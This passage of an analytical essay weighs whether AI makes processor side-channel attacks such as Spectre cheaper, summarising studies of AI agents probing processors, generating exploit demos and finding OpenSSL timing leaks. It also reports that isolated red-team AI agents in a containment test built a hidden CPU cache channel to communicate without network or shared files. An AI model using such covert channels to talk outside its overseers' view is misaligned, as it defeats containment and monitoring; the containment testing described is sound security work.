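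The tools that criminals use would also be evidence. Those who had the cracked copy of CANVAS could choose among more than 800 exploits, including one for Spectre. If investigators found traces of many of the others but never of the Spectre exploit, that would support the skeptics.

### Whether AI makes these attacks cheaper

The skeptics' case depends largely on expertise being scarce, and AI could make that less of an obstacle. An attacker needs to understand the processor, write the exploit, and run it against a victim. Researchers have automated parts of the first two steps.

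In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a team of AI agents that works out undocumented properties of a processor by designing and running experiments and interpreting the measurements. The properties included how the processor predicts branches and whether its cores share a cache, both of which help determine whether a Spectre attack is possible. The agents gave the right answer in 65 of 80 attempts on a commercial processor and 83 of 100 on a simulated one. The simulator is the better test of whether they can investigate an unfamiliar design, because the researchers changed its settings and hid them from the agents.

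With five attempts at each question, the agents found the right answer at least once for 15 of 16 properties on the commercial processor and for all 20 on the simulator. However, an attacker would not know which of the five answers was right. Both processors used the RISC-V instruction set, whereas the published attacks on clouds targeted Intel and AMD processors.

In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) had language models from 2024 and 2025 write programs that demonstrate known attacks. One working program cost $1.25 and took less than four minutes to produce. The best success rates were 100% for Spectre variant 1 and 80% for Prime+Probe.

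These results still depended on human experts. In a separate test with one model on an Arm server processor, a run counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the secret bytes. A single agent failed in all ten runs. It succeeded in five of ten when it could consult notes based on working attacks, and a version with two agents succeeded in seven. The programs ran on test machines, so the $1.25 doesn't include the cost of finding a victim in a cloud or getting past a provider's defenses.

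AI has also found new leaks in software. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* describes a timing leak in OpenSSL's code for SM2 signatures on 64-bit Arm processors, which could in principle let someone who measures the timing remotely recover a private key. New processor flaws seemed harder to find. Around May 2026, Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* noted that the flaws disclosed from work with Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, two models with advanced security skills, included no processor side channels like Spectre or Meltdown.

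By October, AI agents had communicated through a known kind of channel, without a network connection or shared files. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to test its own containment. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that agents in separate virtual machines communicated through the processor cache. Those agents were cooperating, which is much easier than stealing data from a victim who isn't trying to send any.

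Cheaper expertise would not help all attackers equally. The average cost of a theft is

development cost / number of thefts + cost of each theft.

Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 to develop and each theft then costs $50 in rented machines. A single theft costs $100,050, but 1,000 thefts average $150 each. If AI cuts the development cost to $10,000, a single theft costs $10,050, about a tenth as much, while the average over 1,000 thefts falls only to $60. AI would therefore make the largest difference to attackers who want one particular secret or can't reuse their work.

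Much of the expert work in the L1TF attack had to be done only once. The positions of the hypervisor's records stayed the same across each provider's hosts, and Hertogh and colleagues were confident that software could automate the manual search for them. AI can't shorten the hours the attack spends reading memory unless it finds a faster method.

AI makes other kinds of attack easier too. The AI system that found the SM2 timing leak also found a memory error in OpenSSL that had gone unnoticed since 2009 and might let an attacker run their own code. An attacker with a flaw like that may not need a side channel. Side channels will become more attractive only if AI reduces the work they require faster than it reduces the work other attacks require, or if defenders use AI to fix the more easily exploited flaws first.
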